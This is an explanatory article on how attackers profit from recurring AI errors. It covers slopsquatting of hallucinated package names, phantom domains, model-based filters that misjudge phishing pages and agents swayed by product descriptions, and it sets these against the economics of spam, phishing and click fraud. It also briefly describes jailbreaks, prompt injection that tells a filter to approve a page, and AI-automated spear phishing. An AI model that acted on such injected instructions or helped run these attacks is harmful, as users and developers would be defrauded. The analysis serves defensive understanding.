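# When a recurring AI error becomes worth an attacker's investment

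## What is a systematic AI error, and how can an attacker use one?

A systematic AI error is a mistake that an AI system repeats in the same form across different users or requests, and that an attacker can use but did not cause. Many mistakes made by large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are not systematic. A wrong date in one summary, for example, misleads one reader and may never recur. But if a model refers thousands of programmers to the same non-existent piece of software, a criminal can publish harmful software under that name and wait for them to install it. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a car navigation system that sometimes directs drivers to an empty field, where somebody who has noticed the fault lies in wait.

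An error is "usable" in this definition only if it gives an outsider something to act on, such as an unclaimed name or a predictable wrong verdict. If a model misspells the same word for everybody, the error recurs, but nobody can steal anything with it. The error must also take the same form each time. An attacker who has registered one invented name gains nothing when the model invents a different one.

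### Random, systematic and induced errors

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so the same question gets nearly the same answer each time. At higher settings, the answers vary more. Users cannot change the setting on most reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, according to *Latent Coherence* (2026). Some errors are unlucky draws that disappear when the user asks again, but others recur because the model gives the wrong answer a high probability.

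Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two components separately. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split the error as follows:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the model's total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0 (the model errs the same way every time) to 1 (every error is inconsistent). Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A. A model that answers C on all 30 tries scores 0, and a model that switches options between tries scores higher.

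In the 2025 models tested, failures became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. On easy questions, however, the larger models of one family erred more consistently than the smaller ones. This second result probably matters more to an attacker, because the requests that many people make in similar words, such as which package to install or where to log in, tend to be short and simple. Still, a high bias score does not establish a systematic error in the sense used here, because it is measured by asking one model the same question repeatedly, while an attacker needs a mistake that recurs when different users word the question differently.

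Induced errors differ from systematic ones because an attacker causes them through crafted input. The familiar example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to disobey its developers' instructions. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) mentions a group that got forbidden answers by posing its questions in ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. In contrast, *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports errors that occurred without crafted input. Researchers at Netcraft, an internet security company, asked a model in plain language where to log in to 50 well-known brands, and 34 percent of the 131 addresses in its answers did not belong to the brand. One can tell the two kinds of error apart by asking whether the model would make the same mistake if nobody had tailored the input.

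### One model, millions of users

A company's two hundred customer-service clerks differ in what they know and how they work. One clerk may believe a story that another would question, and may be more alert in the morning than at the end of a shift. A fraudster who finds a story that works on one clerk can't be sure it will work on another. If the company replaces the clerks with a model, every customer deals with a copy of the same program, and each copy is equally likely to accept a given story, so a story that works once is likely to work again.

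The fraudster can also test an attack before using it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, assume an attacker who can use the same models as the victims but cannot alter them. That is a modest assumption for any model on public sale. Sending such a model ten thousand test questions looks much like ordinary use, whereas making that many calls to a help desk would draw attention.

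Researchers call the wide use of one decision system algorithmic monoculture. The computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed it formally in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they found that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would, because the shared rule's failures coincide.

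Schneier and Sanders write that human mistakes cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, vary with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance. They write that language models instead err at seemingly random times and across all subjects, with as much confidence as when they are right. For example, a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats.

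Schneier and Sanders's point about confidence helps explain why these attacks can work, since readers can't tell from the tone of an answer that it is wrong. But the errors may be less random than they appear. One user sees each odd mistake once and finds no pattern, while the same mistake may be quite regular across a million users. Schneier and Sanders themselves note one such pattern, a tendency for models to favour words common in their training data, for example by guessing familiar place names when the question concerns more exotic ones.

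Code provides more direct evidence. When Spracklen and colleagues restricted models from 2024 to their more probable tokens, the share of invented package names rose slightly. They infer that a model would still invent packages if it always chose the most probable token, so an invented name can be the model's best guess.

This also limits a remedy that Schneier and Sanders propose: asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers. Doing so averages out random errors but does little about a mistake that recurs under every wording. *Latent Coherence* tested whether the probability judgments of seven models were consistent with one another, and in some of the models the inconsistencies persisted when the questions were reworded.

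Models from different companies also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with one third if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors moved exactly together.

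These figures need careful reading because some wrong answers look plausible to everybody, and every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any finding of excessive agreement depends on how one expects independent models to behave and on which models and questions one compares. Agreement on multiple-choice tests also doesn't carry over directly to invented names, because each test question has only three wrong answers, while a model could invent millions of package names. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81 percent of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the models they tested. An attacker can therefore count more on one model repeating an invented name than on several models inventing the same one.

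### A slopsquatting case, step by step

Slopsquatting means registering a software package under a name that AI models invent. According to *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word. The word plays on typosquatting, an older trick in which an attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular name to catch people who mistype it.

The trick works because programmers rarely write all their code themselves. They add packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, from a package registry, a public collection from which a single command downloads and installs a package by name. PyPI serves the programming language Python, and npm serves JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to either, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*.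 The first person to request an unclaimed name generally gets it.

The attacker puts ordinary programming questions to a model, notes which packages in the answers do not exist, and uploads a harmful package under one of those names. Later, a developer who has had no contact with the attacker asks the same model, or a related one, for code, and the answer includes a line that calls for the invented package. This is a hallucination, which is false or made-up output that reads as plausibly as the rest. Churilov found invented packages in 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the package references from five models in 2026. When the developer runs the install command, the package manager, which is the tool that fetches packages, finds the name in the registry and installs the attacker's package. The attacker's code then runs on the developer's machine. If nobody had registered the name, the command would have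 failed.

Registering the package also defeats the obvious precaution of checking that it exists. A careful developer who looks it up will find it, perhaps with convincing documentation that the attacker wrote.

Models from different companies sometimes invent the same package name, and Churilov suggests two reasons. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name, and several companies train their models on the same public text. Models may also extend a naming convention to a case where it does not apply. Neither reason involves an attacker, and a correction by one company does not change the other companies' models.

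Sometimes no person reads the name, because a coding agent installs the package itself. An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out. A coding agent may search the web, run tests and install packages. In tests for TrendAI's *Slopsquatting*, agents that could reason and search the web invented about half as many package names as models without those abilities, but they still invented some.

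A case from January 2026 shows most of the sequence, though it ended harmlessly. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, was looking for packages that people mention but nobody has published (Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*). He found one such name in 237 repositories, or project folders, on the code-sharing site GitHub. He traced it to a batch of 47 instruction files for agents, which a model had written and somebody had published in October 2025, apparently without review. The model seems to have blended the names of two real packages. Other people then copied the files, and somebody translated one into Japanese. The files told agents to use npx, a command that fetches a package from npm and runs it after a yes-or-no prompt. Eriksen observes that agents, like most people, answer yes.

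Eriksen registered the name with an empty package and watched the downloads. There were about 74 on the first day, which Eriksen attributes to automatic copying and security scanners, and 12 over the next five days, when an unwanted package normally gets none. Eriksen thinks agents made those 12 downloads, which is plausible, though download counts do not show who made them. The case also differs from the basic sequence, because the model may have made the mistake only once or twice, and people spread it by copying the files. This difference would not have mattered to an attacker, since the requests all went to one name.

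Attackers can exploit invented web addresses in the same way. *ClaimMirage* (2026) explains that whoever registers a domain such as example.com can normally create further addresses under it, such as help.example.com. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that AI models consistently invent domains for real brands. Its *Phantom Squatting* uses the term "phantom domain" for an unregistered domain that models present as belonging to a real organisation. An attacker can register a phantom domain and put a fake login page there, and a user who trusts the model's answer will visit it without receiving a suspicious email.

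### Four ways to use an error

Taking over an invented name is only one of the ways in which an attacker can use a systematic error:

1. Occupy an address the model invents, whether a package name, a repository or a phantom domain, and wait for the people and agents that the model sends there.
2. Search for a flaw the model keeps writing, since Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* that six code-writing models repeat the same weaknesses across applications and rewordings, although the team counted warnings from scanning tools and not successful break-ins.
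3. Submit a case the model will misjudge, such as a fraudulent web page of the kind that a model-based filter lets through (the best model in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) caught about 94 percent of real phishing pages).
4. Shape an option so that a biased model picks it, as in the shopping experiments of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), where a single AI rewrite of a product's description significantly raised its market share in a quarter of the trials.

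The attacks differ in how exactly the error must repeat. An attacker who registers a name catches only the answers that contain that exact name. Someone looking for a recurring flaw needs only the same type of weakness to appear in many different programs. A seller needs only a tendency, because a small shift in an agent's choices can bring in extra sales.

Submitting a case and shaping an option are both close to inducing an error, because the attacker supplies what the model reads. If a filter passes a certain kind of harmful page even when the page's maker has never heard of the filter, that blind spot is a systematic error, and an attacker can exploit it by submitting another page of the same kind. An attacker who hides an instruction in the page telling the model to approve it has caused the error. In the shopping experiments, agents favoured products in certain positions on the page.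 No seller created this bias, and an update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the favoured row from the bottom to the top. A product description that a seller has tuned against the model by trial and error is harder to classify. It exploits a systematic error if it appeals to a preference that the model also shows among untuned descriptions.

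## How does an attacker work out whether an attack will pay?

Whichever of these uses an attacker has in mind, the attack has to earn more than it costs. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the condition as:

E{G} − C > 0

E{G} is the attacker's average gain across all attempts, including failures. C is the average cost of an attempt, including finding the victim, breaking in and turning access into money. If one attempt in 10,000 brings in $1,000, the average gain is 10 cents, and an attacker who spends 11 cents per attempt loses money.

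Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that online attacks cost more than is commonly assumed. If they cost practically nothing, criminals would attack every target continuously, and spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic. Much of the cost comes after the break-in. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", a person who receives the stolen money and sends it on in an irreversible form. Each mule can handle one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. Thieves can steal passwords faster than they can recruit mules, which Herley thinks is why stolen logins reportedly sell for fractions of a penny per dollar.

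Costs also differ in how they grow. In a scalable attack, the total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked, a distinction Herley had already drawn in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, the test is:

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

Attacking twice as many people must cost far less than twice as much. Mass phishing meets this condition, but a fraud that needs hours of personal correspondence with each victim does not, even if it begins with a mass email. Registering an invented package name meets it easily, since the upload costs the same whether ten people install the package or ten thousand.

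### The cost of wrong targets

An attacker who has to spend something on each target needs to know which targets are worth it. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, works out when an attacker can skip this question and attack everybody. Let d be the density of worthwhile targets, meaning their share of the population. Each worthwhile target yields a net gain G, and each of the others wastes the cost C. Attacking everybody pays only if d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C, which rearranges to:

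d > C / (G + C)

Suppose a fraudster spends $20 worth of time on each person, and one person in a hundred pays. The 99 who don't pay cost $1,980, so the fraudster profits only if the one victim yields more than $1,980 after subtracting the $20 spent on that victim.

If the density is too low for that, the attacker has to pick targets by some outward sign, such as their job or postcode. Finding a good enough sign is hard. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit. The sign must then be about 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everybody else. Mammograms, according to figures Herley cites, flag about 94 percent of women who have cancer and 6.5 percent of those who don't, a ratio of only 14.5. Doctors reached that ratio after decades of work on millions of cases, whereas an attacker who has not yet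 found many victims has few cases to learn from.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured this cost in October 2025, in a project with the AI company Anthropic. They had an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 look for flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agent examined 2,849 contracts in simulation at an average cost of $1.22 each, or $3,476 in total. It found two flaws worth $3,694 together, for a net profit of $109 per flaw. By Herley's formula, a search at these prices pays only if more than 0.066 percent of the contracts are exploitable, and the actual share was 0.070 percent. The team had already narrowed the pool from 9.4 million contracts using cheap checks, such as whether a contract's token had enough money behind it. Examining all 9.4 million at $1.22 each would have cost about $11.5 million.

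Herley argues that some scammers use far-fetched emails to screen their targets. A story about a West African fortune puts off nearly everyone who would later see through the fraud, so the scammer spends time only on the most gullible.

A model that invents an address sends victims to the attacker, so people who never see the address or ignore it cost the attacker nothing. When C is close to zero, the density of victims the attacker needs to make a profit is also close to zero.

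The attacker still has to work out which invented name people will request, and pays for that work even if nobody requests the chosen name. If somebody has to search each compromised machine by hand for something to sell, each victim again adds to the cost.

### Why most people go unharmed

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2013) start by asking why so few users have their accounts hijacked when most people are careless about security. In one survey they cite, 90 percent of respondents reused passwords across accounts, and 20 percent had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. By the estimates they quote, criminals hijack the accounts of fewer than 5 percent of users in a year.

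Their explanation is that an attack on everybody has to pay on average, and it is not enough that it would pay against one well-chosen victim. In simplified notation, they write the attacker's expected profit as:

expected profit = (1 − p) × Σ(sᵢ × Gᵢ) − C(N)

Here p is the probability that a bank or other provider stops the fraud, sᵢ is the probability that user i falls for the attack, and Gᵢ is what the attacker gains from that user. The sum runs over all N users attacked.

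Suppose that 1 percent of people use their dog's name as their bank password, that a program can discover the dog's name for 1 percent of them, and that it can discover the bank username for 1 percent of those. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people attacked. If each account contains $100 and a hundred attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same accounts, and each can expect a hundredth of the money, which is a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked.

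An attacker can't target only the people with weak passwords, because nothing identifies them in advance. Attacking fewer people also doesn't reduce the cost proportionally. Florêncio and Herley give the example of a spammer who might reach 350 million people for $100 but could not reach 3.5 million for $1.

Careless people often escape attack because everyone else's precautions make it unprofitable. Florêncio and Herley conclude that varied precautions matter more than strong ones, and that everybody can be careless as long as they are careless in different ways. A systematic AI error weakens this protection because it leads many people into the same mistake.

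### A formula for AI errors

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simpler formula, which they adapt from research on ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays):

value = profit per exploit × number affected − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

The cost of developing an exploit, a working method of using a flaw, is fixed. The attacker pays it before the first victim, and it stays the same however many follow. Carlini and colleagues estimate that even with a fixed cost of $1,000, an attacker would need at least several thousand potential targets to expect any profit. Attackers have therefore preferred popular software, since a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to change that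 by making flaws cheaper to find.

To apply the formula to a systematic error, one has to break down the number affected. The calculation needs six quantities:

- Relevant requests (n): the number of requests per day on which the error could appear.
- Exploit lifetime (T): the number of days until somebody takes the attack down or blocks it, or a change in the model makes it useless.
- Hit rate (h): the share of relevant requests that produce the exact error the attacker has prepared for.
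- Success rate (a): the share of hits on which a person or agent acts and the attack then works.
- Net gain (g): what the attacker earns from one successful hit, after the cost of turning access into money.
- Fixed cost (F): what the attacker spends before the first victim, on finding the error and preparing the attack.

Multiplying n by T gives all the relevant requests during the life of the attack. Multiplying by h leaves the hits, and multiplying by a leaves the successes. Each success earns g, so:

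profit = n × T × h × a × g − F

Setting the profit to zero and solving for h gives the break-even hit rate, the lowest at which the attacker recovers the fixed cost:

break-even hit rate = F / (n × T × a × g)

Suppose developers ask a model 2,000 questions a day that it could answer with a particular invented package name. The attacker's package stays up for 30 days, one hit in five succeeds, and each success earns $5. These four figures are assumptions. The fixed cost is $1,160, Churilov's estimate of the model fees for a large search for invented names. Such a search would turn up many names, so an attacker could spread the cost across them.

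Over 30 days there are 60,000 relevant requests. Each hit is worth $1 on average, since one in five earns $5. The attacker therefore needs 1,160 hits, or about 1.9 percent of requests, to recover $1,160. The attacker loses $560 if the model produces the name in 1 percent of its answers and makes $1,840 if it does so in 5 percent.

The formula has no cost per attempt because the victims come to the attacker. It would need one for attacks in which the attacker submits each case, such as a false invoice sent to an AI system that approves payments. The attacker would then recover some of the fixed cost only if the expected gain from each submission exceeded the cost of making it.

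### Which inputs change the answer most

The break-even hit rate is proportional to the fixed cost and inversely proportional to n, T, a and g, so doubling the fixed cost doubles it and doubling any of the others halves it. The success rate cannot exceed 1, so raising it from 0.2 can lower the break-even rate by a factor of five at most, whereas the number of requests and the net gain can each vary by a factor of thousands.

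| Change to the example | Break-even hit rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.9% |
| 200 relevant requests a day | 19% |
| 20 relevant requests a day | 193% (cannot pay) |
| Exploit lifetime of 3 days | 19% |
| Success rate of 1 | 0.4% |
| Net gain of $0.14 | 69% |
| Net gain of $500 | 0.02% |
| Fixed cost of $116 | 0.2% |

A break-even rate above 100 percent means the attack would lose money even if the model made the error every time. In this example, that happens with fewer than 39 relevant requests a day. Even an error that occurs every time can therefore be unprofitable to exploit, because too few people ask the question.

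The 14-cent gain is realistic for an attacker who only sells access to compromised computers. Herley reports a price of $100 to $180 per thousand machines in developed countries, based on research from 2011. At 14 cents per machine, the attacker would need a hit rate of 69 percent. An attacker who could take $500 from each victim would need only two hits in 10,000 requests, but would recover the fixed cost with three successes, so the result of a single attack would depend heavily on luck.

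Competition raises the hit rate an attacker needs to break even. Only one attacker can own a given package name, and Florêncio and Herley point out that the average return is the same whether attackers share a victim or the first one shuts the others out. Suppose five attackers each spend $1,160 on a search and choose the same name. If each has a one-in-five chance of registering it first, each needs a hit rate of 9.7 percent to break even on average.

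An attacker may pass up an attack that clears its break-even rate if a better option is available. Florêncio and Herley describe a method for fooling shop terminals into accepting a stolen European bank card without its PIN. Criminals had little reason to use it while European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked that protection. Exploiting an AI error likewise has to be a better use of a criminal's time and money than ordinary phishing.

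### Requests and hit rate must match

Taking n from one set of requests and h from another can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose 2,000 people a day ask how to connect to a particular database, and the model gives the attacker's package name to 2 percent of them, which makes 40 hits a day. If n instead counts all 200,000 programming questions the model receives each day, h falls to 0.02 percent and the result is still 40 hits. But multiplying the 200,000 questions by the 2 percent rate would give 4,000 hits, a hundred times too many.

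It is easy to make this mistake with published error rates because researchers use different denominators. Churilov found that GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages of the five models as a share of package mentions (5.0 percent) but the lowest as a share of all answers (2.2 percent). The main reason is that it refused or returned no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts, and those answers contain no packages. Rates also vary by programming language. Depending on the model, 3.9 to 5.9 percent of answers to Python questions contained an invented package, compared with 0.6 to 1.1 percent for JavaScript. An attacker who planned to register a JavaScript package would greatly overestimate the takings by using a combined rate for both languages.

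None of these rates is a hit rate, because they count every invented name and not only the one the attacker has registered.

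## What do spam, phishing and click fraud show about which attacks pay?

Researchers have seldom been able to fill in the whole profit formula for a real attack, because criminals don't publish their financial records. They have come closest with spam, phishing and click fraud. All three can reach millions of people at little extra cost, but they earn less than that reach suggests, for different reasons.

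### Spam and the price of sending

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale. The researchers hijacked part of a working spam operation run on Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely). Storm's master servers issued orders, its worker machines sent the emails, and its proxy machines carried messages between the two. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which Storm took on as proxies. They then changed the orders passing through these proxies so that links in the emails led to the researchers' websites.

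These sites were harmless copies of the criminals' own. One imitated an online pharmacy that mostly sold potency drugs, and it showed an error message to anyone who clicked "Checkout". The other imitated a greeting-card site that tricked visitors into installing Storm's malware (harmful software), but the researchers replaced the malware with a program that only reported when someone ran it. Storm would have sent the emails anyway, so the study added no spam, and the people who clicked reached a safer site.

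The researchers followed the pharmacy campaign for 26 days in March and April 2008, along with two shorter campaigns that spread the malware:

| | Pharmacy | Postcard (malware) | April Fool (malware) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Messages delivered (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
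| Attempted purchases or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Addresses per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

"Delivered" means only that the recipient's mail server accepted the message. Spam filters could still divert it, and on the team's test accounts at Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail, fewer than one pharmacy email in 10,000 reached the inbox. Many people on the list never saw the offer, so the rate of one sale per 12.4 million addresses reflects filtering as well as recipients' decisions not to buy.

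In the malware campaigns, about one visitor in 12 ran the program, while only one in 376 visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy anything. But at the 10 to 18 cents per machine that Herley reports, all 541 infected computers would have sold for less than $100, about the price of a single pharmacy order. Storm's operators did better by keeping such machines and using them to send more spam.

A spammer who hired a botnet for the pharmacy campaign at the market price would have lost money. Kanich and colleagues put that price at a little under $80 per million emails, so the campaign would have cost more than $25,000, and its 28 orders came to only $2,731.88. The spammer would have paid close to $1,000 for each sale of about $100, and the pharmacy's operators would probably have kept half of the $100. To break even at the market price, the spammer needed one sale per 610,000 emails. At the actual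 sales rate, sending would have had to be about 20 times cheaper. Advertising by post costs at least $250 per thousand letters, but about 2 percent of recipients respond, so each response costs only about $12.

Storm nevertheless kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues suggest that the botnet's operators were selling the drugs themselves and so did not pay the market price for sending spam. Their main cost would then have been the labour of writing and maintaining the software, which the researchers guess took two or three good programmers. The evidence is circumstantial. The pharmacy emails went to much the same addresses as the malware emails, which only the operators had a reason to send.

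The team estimated that it saw about 1.5 percent of the botnet. On that basis, the whole botnet would have generated roughly $7,000 a day in pharmacy sales, and $3.5 million in a year of continuous sending, before the pharmacy took its share. These estimates rest on only 28 orders, so chance alone could have put them off by a third or more. It is also unknown whether the 28 customers would have completed their payments.

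A spammer who finds a buyer still has to collect the money, which is harder to do cheaply. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010 (*Click Trajectories*, 2011). They placed more than 100 orders with the advertised shops, which sold medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. For 76 orders, they could identify the bank that had accepted the card payment on the seller's behalf. These orders went through only 13 banks, and three of them handled payments for over 95 percent of the goods, weighted by how heavily spam advertised each shop. The 95 percent figure assumes that all shops in the same sales programme used the same bank, as nearly all the test orders indicated.

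The other parts of the business were easy to replace. A web domain could cost less than $1, and hosting from a company that ignored complaints started at about $30 a month. But an account for card payments took days or weeks to set up, and few banks knowingly accepted such customers. Levchenko and colleagues placed more orders over the next four months and found that many of the sales programmes had changed banks, but almost always to another of the same 13. Only one new bank appeared. The shortage of willing banks limited spammers much as the shortage of money mules limits thieves with stolen passwords, so payment is an obvious place to intervene.

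### Phishing and the shared pool of victims

Herley and Florêncio (2008) argue in *A Profitless Endeavor* that phishing pays badly because it is easy. A phisher has nothing to sell or ship, and one in a newspaper story had bought all the software he needed for $60. If phishing paid well, more people would take it up until it paid no better than their other options.

So far this describes any trade that is easy to enter. Herley and Florêncio add that phishers also shrink the total amount available to them, as trawlers do when too many fish the same waters. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons: nobody can fence off the resource, so each user takes as much as is individually worthwhile, and together they run it down. The resource here is X, the money that phishers could steal. In simplified notation:

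change in X = f(X) − m × H

f(X) is the rate at which the pool would grow if nobody touched it, and H is the rate at which phishers steal from it. The multiplier m is at least 1, because a victim who loses some money may guard the rest more carefully. If the pool is to stay the same size, phishers can take no more than f(X)/m. More phishing leaves a smaller pool, so beyond some point additional effort brings in less money in total.

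In an invented example, phishers who together work E thousand hours a year earn an average of 40 − 0.4E dollars an hour. Their total takings peak at $1 million, when they work 50,000 hours. But if they could earn $10 an hour in other jobs, newcomers have a reason to join until phishing also pays $10 an hour. That happens at 75,000 hours, when total takings have fallen to $750,000, the same amount they could have earned in other jobs. A single gang with no competitors would stop at 37,500 hours and make $562,500 more than it could have earned elsewhere.

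If a new tool halves the cost of an hour's phishing to $5, the first people to use it profit for a while. Then others join in, effort rises to 87,500 hours, and total takings drop to $437,500. Herley and Florêncio conclude that easier phishing means less money stolen overall, and that a growing volume of phishing emails may be a sign of poor returns. In Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley said that phishing pays like other low-skill work.

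The conclusion about total losses holds only if phishers are already past the peak. In the same example, with a cost of $25 an hour, they would stop at 37,500 hours, before the peak, and a slightly cheaper tool would raise their takings. Herley and Florêncio reply that, by one estimate, two-thirds of the population had already received phishing emails, which leaves few people for newcomers to discover. This suggests that the peak has passed, but people who received an email had not necessarily been robbed or learned to be careful. The claim about average pay is safer because it requires only that people can enter the business freely.

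Herley and Florêncio also estimated how much phishers take. Two measurements, one from a browser toolbar and one from the visitor logs of phishing sites, implied that about 0.37 percent of web users typed a password into a phishing page each year. The researchers assumed that half of them had their accounts compromised and that each of those victims lost $200, the median in a survey. For 165 million American users, that makes $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of a widely quoted survey estimate. They warn that their figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Another team had counted 113,000 participants in an underground market. If all of them had split the $61 million equally, each would have received about $540.

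Herley and Florêncio argue that phishing can persist despite low earnings, even if no individual stays in the business. Stories of easy money attract newcomers, who overestimate what they will earn, and some of the disappointed veterans turn to selling them tools and services. There can therefore be more attackers than the profits would justify.

### Why an absurd letter can earn more

Fake login pages collect passwords without the phisher's attention, but a fraud that needs a long correspondence takes time for every reply. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains that in the "Nigerian" fraud Herley analysed, the largest cost comes from people who reply and then drop out without paying. According to a passage from Herley's paper quoted in Bitdefender's *The more ridiculous the Nigerian scam*, a less far-fetched letter would almost certainly attract more replies, including more from people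 who would eventually pay, but would earn less overall.

In an invented example, each reply costs the scammer $20 in time and each person who pays sends $2,000. A plausible letter brings 1,000 replies and 12 payments, for a profit of $4,000. An absurd one brings only 100 replies and 8 payments, but the profit is $14,000.

The absurd letter loses its advantage if replies become cheap to answer. If a language model handles the correspondence for $1 per reply, the plausible letter earns $23,000 and the absurd one $15,900. A scammer with such a tool would earn more by writing more convincing letters, despite the wasted conversations. Herley's argument therefore explains why scammers who answer their own mail send absurd letters, but it doesn't show that frauds will stay easy to recognise.

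### What AI does to the cost of phishing

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI could do the labor-intensive part of another fraud, spear phishing, in which each message is written for a particular person. Spear phishing normally scales badly because somebody has to research each target. The researchers needed about 34 minutes per person when they did this by hand for four people. Their automated tool searched the web for information about the target, wrote a profile and composed an email for about 4 cents in model fees.

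The team divided 101 volunteers into four groups. In the group that received an ordinary scam email, 12 percent clicked on the link. The click rate was 54 percent for emails written by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated emails, and 56 percent for automated emails that a person had checked and sometimes corrected. The groups, with about 25 people each, were too small to distinguish the last three results. The tool found accurate and useful information about 88 percent of its targets.

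Heiding and colleagues then estimated whether such a system would repay its development cost, which they put at 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. They took $136 as the yield of a successful phish. Nobody had good data on how many clicks lead to a theft, so they borrowed the rate at which clicks on legitimate websites lead to sales, with a median of 2.35 percent. On these assumptions each email brings in:

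0.54 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.72

Subtracting about 14 cents for computing, sending and a minute of the phisher's time at Russian wages leaves roughly $1.58. The system breaks even after 10,213 targets. That number falls to 2,859 at the highest conversion rate considered, 7.9 percent, and rises to 54,123 at the lowest, 0.6 percent.

Automation also changes which attacks are profitable. At the 2.35 percent rate and Russian wages, a human expert would make $2 an hour less from spear phishing than from an ordinary job, while someone with the automated system would make about $95 an hour more. A personalized email costs 4 cents, about 500 times the market price of one of Storm's spam emails, but personalization may raise the response rate by a much larger factor.

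This estimate may overstate how often strangers would click, because the volunteers came from universities, had told the researchers where and what they studied, and were expecting targeted marketing emails. Its main weakness is that it leaves out the work of turning a click into money, and the study did not measure thefts. Ten thousand targets would yield about 130 paying victims. At one or two transfers per money mule, moving the money would take between 65 and 130 mules, and cheaper emails would not make them easier to recruit.

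Heiding and colleagues add that the large profits may last only until people and companies adapt. Herley and Florêncio's model suggests profits would also decline because others can build the same tool and email the same people. The experiment used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Newer models can do the research and writing better, but the size of the pool and the difficulty of cashing out do not depend on the AI model.

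### Click fraud and small automatic payments

Spam and phishing both need a person to make a mistake, while click fraud can work without one. Advertisers normally pay a search engine for an advertisement only if somebody clicks on it. Many of these advertisements appear on websites and apps owned by other companies, known as publishers. The search engine typically keeps 30 percent of the price of a click there and pays the publisher 70 percent, according to *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014). The publisher may pass advertisements on to smaller publishers and pay them part of its share, and the search engine may never learn who they are.

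A dishonest publisher at the end of this chain can earn money by having programs click on the advertisements. Each click is worth too little for anyone to examine by hand, so the advertising network's computers count it and credit the publisher automatically. Programs are well suited to this fraud because they can click all day and don't have to persuade anyone. The money also arrives as ordinary advertising income, through so many intermediaries that investigators have trouble following it. Click fraudsters therefore avoid much of the difficulty that phishers have with stolen funds.

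ZeroAccess, a botnet studied by Pearce and colleagues, had an estimated 1.9 million computers in August 2013. Its operators had earlier used it to sell fake antivirus software, then switched to mining bitcoin and clicking on advertisements. One of its programs opened a hidden browser window, visited a list of publishers' sites and clicked on the advertisements there. The computer's owner saw nothing, though the traffic could reach 50 megabytes an hour.

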